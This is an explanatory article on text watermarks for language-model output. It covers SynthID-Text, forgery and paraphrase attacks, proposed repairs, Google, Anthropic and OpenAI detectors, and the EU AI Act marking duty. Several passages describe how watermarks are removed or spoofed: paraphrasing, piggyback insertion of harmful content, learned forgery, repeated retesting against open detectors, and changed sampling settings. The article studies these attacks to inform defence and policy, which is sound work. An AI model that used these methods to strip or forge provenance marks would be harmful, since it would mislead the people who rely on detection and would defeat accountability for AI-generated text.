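The opposite problem is spoofing, which means producing text that falsely tests positive for someone else's watermark. A forger could use it to make a company's model appear to have written something harmful.

Jovanović and colleagues gave an attacking program 30,000 responses from Llama 2 7B, watermarked with SynthID-Text, to learn from, then had it write new texts of about 450 tokens. A text counted as a success if GPT-4 judged it to be of high quality and it fooled the detector at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Only 4% of the texts succeeded, compared with more than 80% for two red-green watermarks.

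Researchers added SynthID-Text's components to a red-green scheme one at a time to see which ones made it resistant to forgery. The forger's success rate fell from 82% to 15% when they lengthened the context used for the seed, to 9% when they added tournament sampling, and to 4% when they added repeated context masking, which leaves the forger less watermarked text to learn from. Tripling the number of responses raised the rate back to 15%. Using the Bayesian detector then cut it to 5%, apparently because that detector also learns the watermarked model's style, and the forger was writing with a different model.

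The 4% figure isn't necessarily an upper limit, since Jovanović and colleagues reused an existing attack without adapting it to SynthID-Text. However, the forgeries left statistical traces, and in a sample of 2,000 attempts, a separate test could often distinguish them from genuine watermarked text.

The longer context also helps explain why paraphrasing works so well at removing the watermark. Changing a token spoils two scores with one token of context and five with four. If 20% of the tokens change at random, 64% of the scores survive with one token of context and 33% with four. Jovanović and colleagues attribute the largest loss of robustness to the longer context, and suspect that tournament sampling reduces it further. However, the longer context makes the watermark harder to forge, because an attacker has to learn which tokens the key makes more likely after each context. With a vocabulary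 of 50,000, there are 50,000 one-token contexts, and the common ones recur often, but there are about $6 \times 10^{18}$ four-token contexts, and most never recur.

Li and colleagues describe a much simpler forgery, piggyback spoofing, that requires no knowledge of the key. Someone inserts harmful content into a genuine watermarked text, and because most of the original tokens remain, the altered text can still test positive. Robustness to small edits makes this worse, because a detector that still flags text after a few words change will also flag it after someone adds "not" to a sentence about whether a medicine is safe. A positive result is therefore evidence that a model produced much of the wording, but not that it produced every statement.

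### Whether any watermark could survive

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues argued in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker who wants to preserve the quality of the output. Their proof mainly assumes that the attacker can judge whether an answer to the prompt is good, and can make random changes that preserve quality reasonably often. Repeating these changes must also be able to reach the whole range of good answers in a practical amount of time.

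Under those assumptions, enough changes turn the watermarked answer into something close to a random good answer. A detector that reliably flags the result must also flag a large share of all good answers, including ones the model never wrote. This holds however the watermark works, even if the key is secret.

The second assumption seems more questionable. Many prompts have good answers that differ completely in structure, and an attacker making small changes might not be able to get from one to another without producing bad answers along the way. Judging quality may also be hard in a specialized field, because the attacker may be using the model to make up for a lack of expertise.

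Dathathri and colleagues concede that paraphrasing by a language model weakens generative watermarks, but note that it usually changes the text significantly. For a similar reason, Nemecek and colleagues avoided GPT-4o in their larger test of paraphrase and summary, because a model that could have written the content itself is arguably regenerating it, not just removing a watermark.

This is a fair reply to the theorem, but detection of SynthID-Text still fell to 6.4% in tests with a paraphraser that could only rework the text it was given. Someone who wants to pass off an essay or a product review as their own also rarely cares about keeping the exact wording.

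### Proposed repairs

Most proposed fixes tie the watermark to the meaning of the preceding text instead of its exact tokens. SynGuard, by Han and colleagues, combines SynthID-Text with an earlier method, Semantic Invariant Robust watermarking. One model converts the preceding text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and another converts those numbers into preferences for certain tokens. Passages with similar meanings should produce similar preferences, so a paraphrase should preserve part of the signal. The detector combines a semantic score with the usual mean score, giving the semantic score a weight of 0.7.

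| Change to the text | SynthID-Text F1 | SynGuard F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms, 70% ratio | 0.884 | 0.965 |
| Ten times as much human text | 0.788 | 0.891 |
| Mild DIPPER paraphrase | 0.842 | 0.923 |
| Back-translation through Chinese | 0.711 | 0.777 |

Han and colleagues put the average gain at 11.1%, although the four gains here average closer to 10%. The improvement after back-translation came almost entirely from a drop in the false-positive rate, from 22.5% to 7%. The true-positive rate barely moved, from 67.5% to 68%. They prove that the watermark remains detectable with high probability after any change that preserves meaning, but the proof assumes that the semantic score hardly changes. The detector still missed about a third of back-translated texts, which suggests that this assumption is too strong, at least with a weak translator.

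SynGuard also took about twice as long to run (12.9 seconds per text compared with 6.1), a serious drawback for a large commercial service. Adding semantic preferences to the model's scores makes the watermark distortionary.

Making a watermark harder to remove can make piggyback spoofing easier, and Li and colleagues designed DualGuard to address both problems. It trains two semantic signals to match on harmless text and diverge on harmful text, so that a harmful insertion leaves a detectable mismatch. On news texts from OPT-1.3B, DualGuard detected 86% of paraphrases at a 5% false positive rate, compared with 20.5% for SynthID-Text. Its AUC for identifying spoofed text was 0.93, compared with 0.58 for SynthID-Text, which has no mechanism for this. Like SynGuard, DualGuard needs an additional model to interpret the text as it is generated, and it changes the language model's word probabilities.

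## Open code, detectors and use by other companies, 2024 to 2026

### The open release

Google DeepMind released SynthID-Text as free code when the *Nature* paper came out in October 2024. The reference version is on GitHub, and Hugging Face added the method to Transformers, its library for running open models. Developers can use this code to choose a watermarking key, add the tournament to the last step of their own model's text generation, and train a Bayesian detector for that key. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) notes that Google's released detector uses two thresholds, so it can label a text watermarked, unwatermarked or uncertain.

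The release doesn't let anyone check Gemini's text, because the g-values depend on a key that Google keeps secret. With any other key, an essay from Gemini should score about 0.5, the same as human writing. In remarks reproduced by techyes (2024), Pushmeet Kohli told MIT Technology Review that other developers could use the code to detect text from their own models.

People who run open models can also leave the watermark off, because it is a sampling step outside the model's weights. The code is therefore most useful to companies that run a model on their own servers, where customers can't remove that step.

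### The SynthID Detector

On May 20, 2025, Google announced a web portal where people could upload a file and learn whether it contained a SynthID watermark (Kohli, 2025, *SynthID Detector*). Engadget's *SynthID Detector can check media* (2025) reported that the portal would accept text as well as images, video and audio, and would highlight the parts most likely to carry the watermark. At first, only selected testers could use it. According to ITdaily's *Google launches SynthID detector for recognizing AI-generated content*, they included journalists, media professionals and researchers, and there was a waiting list.

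The Detector opened to everyone on October 7, 2026. Kohli (2026), in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, describes it as a standalone platform for content from Google's AI and from partners' tools. The Detector does not accept text. *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (gen-ai.news, 2026) mentions only images, video and audio. Google staff listed the same three formats in the developer forum thread *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?* and added that no public tool can check text from the Gemini API.

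One reason for leaving text out may be that text watermarks are less reliable. In the small test where SynthID-Text survived none of ten rewrites, Nemecek and colleagues found that Meta's image and video watermarks survived 19 of 20 alterations such as JPEG compression and added noise. Paraphrasing is a more drastic change than compression, but it's also an ordinary way to edit text.

### The European marking duty

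Since August 2, 2026, Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act has required companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The duty covers text as well as images, audio and video. Systems launched before that date have a transition period.

The law doesn't prescribe a method. The law firm Slaughter and May (2026) reports that the European Commission published its *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* on June 10 to help companies comply. Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must comply with the law either way. Around 190 organizations had signed by August, including Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft.

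The Act requires marking to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, notes that no current technique meets all four criteria, and that the code describes how signatories can work towards them. The code also commits signatories to providing detection tools, usually free of charge. According to the law firm PLMJ, however, watermark detection in free-form text is among the mechanisms the code lists as less reliable, and access to those is covered separately. This may help explain why none of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI offers a text detector that anyone can use.

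### Which Gemini text carries the watermark

Google's May 2024 announcement covered text from the Gemini app and website but didn't mention the API, which other companies use to build Gemini into their own products. Whether text from the API is also watermarked became a legal question in 2026, because the Commission's guidelines let those companies rely on marking by the model's provider.

An EU-based maker of a small game asked about watermarking of API text on Google's forum. A staff member replied that text from the API had no watermark and that Google had no plans to add one. On August 19, the staff member corrected this, saying that the SynthID watermark is in text from the API and from two of Google's developer tools, Google AI Studio and Antigravity.

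Other developers asked when this had started and whether it applied to particular models. A later reply said that the company doesn't publish activation dates for each model, referred them to Google's compliance documents, and noted that forum replies aren't legal advice. It also said that a Google Cloud detection service was in private preview for images, with text support in development and no release date.

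The forum correction is the clearest public evidence that API text is watermarked. Developers could not have discovered that the first answer was wrong, because the API returns no watermark metadata and they can't test the text themselves.

### Anthropic's version

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that new Claude models would watermark their text. According to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, it did so by updating a help page instead of making a product announcement. Anthropic then published a fuller explanation on August 14, *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), which describes the method as a version of SynthID-Text and gives the EU AI Act as the reason for adopting it. The watermark applies worldwide because Anthropic doesn't yet have a durable way to limit it by region, and users can't turn it off.

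As evidence that the watermark does not reduce quality, Anthropic cites Google's test on 20 million Gemini responses and says its own tests found no effect on content, creativity or readability. It also acknowledges that the watermark is weaker on short and factual passages. If Claude only corrects the grammar of a human text, only the corrections can carry the watermark, and there may be too few of them to detect it. Light editing probably leaves some of the watermark in place, but a complete rewrite removes it.

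Anthropic says the watermark "isn't applied" where an exact output is necessary, as in much computer code. That could describe tournament sampling, where a token with a probability near 1 wins whatever its g-values are. It could also mean that Anthropic switches the watermark off when entropy falls below some threshold. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday point out that no company discloses whether it uses such a threshold, so outsiders can't tell what share of the output is marked.

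The announcement angered some users, some of whom cancelled their subscriptions. A GitHub tool that supposedly removed the watermark received more than 10,000 stars within a week, although nobody had published evidence that it worked. The most prominent complaint was that watermarking would damage code.

Nemecek and colleagues tested this complaint with the open SynthID-Text code in its non-distortionary setting. They generated answers to 500 general prompts and 364 programming problems, with and without the watermark. They also ran the unwatermarked models a second time to measure how much two unwatermarked answers differ. On prose, the watermark's effect was no larger than this variation. The table gives the results for code, along with detection by mean score.

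| | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs, unwatermarked | 61.4% | 63.8% |
| Correct programs, watermarked | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| AUC for code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| AUC for prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Prose detected at 200 tokens, 1% false positives | 39% | 39% |
| Prose detected at 400 tokens, 1% false positives | 59% | 56% |

The watermark lowered Llama's correctness by about three percentage points and had no measurable effect on Gemma's, so the users' fear was largely misplaced. Detection was the larger problem, as it was barely better than chance on code. Between 25% and 31% of the programs were identical, character for character, with and without the watermark, and most of the others were short. A company that has to make generated code detectable therefore can't rely on this watermark.

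The detection rate for prose was also low. In an earlier experiment, Nemecek and Ayday had detected 86.6% of texts of up to 200 tokens from Gemma 2 9B, more than twice the new rate. Different prompts or settings may explain the gap. Neither experiment tested text from Claude.

Anthropic promised a detection API in August and later opened it as a private preview. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists who can apply, including regulators, law enforcement, news media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and educational organizations. Some businesses that need to check their own Claude output can also get access, but the general public can't.

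The same page lists 19 models that carry the watermark, including several from before August 2026. For six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or related sampling settings. Someone using those models through the API may therefore be able to weaken the watermark without editing the text.

### What a result shows about authorship

A positive result from Anthropic's detector means that Claude was probably involved in producing the text. Anthropic says the detector can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, or from a person's own work that Claude translated or summarized. A university that bans AI-written essays but allows help with language couldn't enforce that rule with the detector alone.

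A negative result is even harder to interpret. The text may be too short, or someone may have paraphrased it or mixed it with other writing. It may also come from another company's model, which uses a different key and possibly a different method. IPTC notes that anyone checking for watermarks currently has to try each system.

Checking more systems also produces more false alarms. Suppose that a teacher could submit an essay to ten companies' detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1%. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one wrongly flags a human essay is

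$$1 - 0.99^{10} \approx 9.6\%$$

Each detector would need a false-positive rate of about 0.1% to bring the combined rate down to 1%, so each would miss more watermarked texts.

### OpenAI's textGrain

OpenAI had a working prototype of Aaronson's watermark in 2022 but didn't release it. In 2024, it explained that even a low false-positive rate would produce many wrong accusations at its scale, and that detection could burden non-native speakers, who rely more on AI for writing help. OpenAI changed its position, at least in Europe, because of the EU law. In *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on October 5, 2026, it announced that it would phase in text watermarking, but called the technology early and significantly limited.

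*OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI would start watermarking eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU within weeks. API customers anywhere could turn the watermark on for selected models, but it was off by default. Approved researchers and expert organizations could apply to use the detector, which indicates only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark.

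OpenAI has used Google's SynthID on images since May 2026, but its text watermark, textGrain, is a different method, closer to Aaronson's Gumbel sampling than to SynthID-Text. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the mechanism. The vocabulary is divided into blocks, and at each step the software combines random numbers from the Gumbel distribution with another random number, $J$, to make some blocks more likely than others. Averaged over $J$, each block keeps its original probability.

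The main difference from Gumbel sampling is a limit on how much the choice can depend on $J$:

$$I(\text{block};J) \le \beta H(P)$$

The left side is the mutual information, the number of bits of information $J$ gives about the chosen block. $H(P)$ is the entropy of the next-token distribution, and $\beta$ is the fraction of that entropy the watermark may use. The four equally likely fruits have 2 bits of entropy. If each is in its own block and $\beta = 0.5$, $J$ can determine at most 1 bit of the choice, and the rest stays random. This limit preserves some of the variety between answers that Gumbel sampling loses, but makes the watermark harder to detect.

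The detector's score also resembles Aaronson's. The detector converts each token's Gumbel number into a value $Y$ between 0 and 1 and adds up $\log\frac{1}{1-Y}$ over the tokens.

At a target false-positive rate of 1%, OpenAI's detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. The detection rate was substantially lower for mathematics, and fell to 17% when a quarter of the words were changed. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or outperformed the other methods it tried, including SynthID for text. Rijo notes that OpenAI published no figures for that comparison, so there is little reason yet to think either method is better.

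### Common standards and independent tests

In *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, Nemecek and colleagues argue that marking of this kind risks becoming symbolic compliance. The EU law requires techniques to be robust as far as is technically feasible, but doesn't specify how many watermarks should survive a paraphrase. Laws often leave such numbers to others, as the US Clean Air Act leaves pollutant levels to the Environmental Protection Agency. But nobody has yet set them for watermarks, so a company can choose a weak watermark, test it in its own way and say that it complies.

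They also think companies have little incentive to do better. A company can improve its reputation cheaply by announcing a watermark, without the expense of making it robust and open to inspection. A company that acts alone may also lose customers to competitors that don't mark their output. The cancelled Claude subscriptions give this some support, although nobody has shown that many users left.

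They propose requiring a minimum true-positive rate at a fixed, low false-positive rate, measured on a named set of tests and confirmed by an accredited auditor. The top mark on a draft scorecard requires detecting at least 95% of watermarked content at a 1% false-positive rate. OpenAI's figure for 400-token psychology passages is about that high, but SynthID-Text's figure for Gemma 7B at the same length is only 85%, even before any editing. Auditors would also need to test the products that people actually use. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed the standard laboratory test for years before independent road tests revealed their real emissions.

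Even a good public detector can't settle some disputes, such as whether a watermark identifies users. Anthropic says its watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, and the published SynthID-Text method supports this. But a company could secretly give each customer a different key and identify the source of a text by finding which key matches. Outsiders couldn't detect this by studying the text. Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday don't accuse Anthropic of doing this, but they argue that only an audit of how it manages its keys could rule it out. They also want companies to release matched samples of watermarked and unwatermarked output, disclose their settings, and let outsiders see detection scores instead of a yes or no.

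One reply is that watermarking was meant to be used alongside other techniques. Google calls it one tool among several, and the EU code combines techniques because each has different weaknesses. Claude, for example, watermarks its text and also attaches signed metadata to supported files. This reply is stronger for images than for text, because copying a paragraph from a chatbot into an email doesn't carry over any file metadata. The watermark may then be the only mark left.

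A stronger objection is that open detectors make watermarks easier to defeat. Someone with unlimited access can keep changing words and retesting until a watermarked text tests negative or a forged one tests positive. Nemecek and colleagues accept this, and propose limits on public queries and a controlled environment for accredited auditors. The objection is a good reason to limit access, but not to leave the companies to test themselves. The private detectors from Anthropic and OpenAI are a step towards outside testing, although each company still decides who gets access.

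Critics also worry that labels create false confidence, because flagging some misleading content can make people more likely to believe the rest. Nemecek and colleagues answer that companies should have to disclose when their watermarks fail. These disclosures would help regulators and researchers, but someone who sees an unflagged post is unlikely to check them before deciding whether to believe it.

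Aaronson took the more modest view in 2024 that a watermark can be worth having if it catches some fraction of misuse. It can catch the many people who pass off a chatbot's answer as their own without bothering to rewrite it. But someone has to be able to run the test, and a teacher or editor who suspects that a text came from Gemini still has no public tool for checking it.
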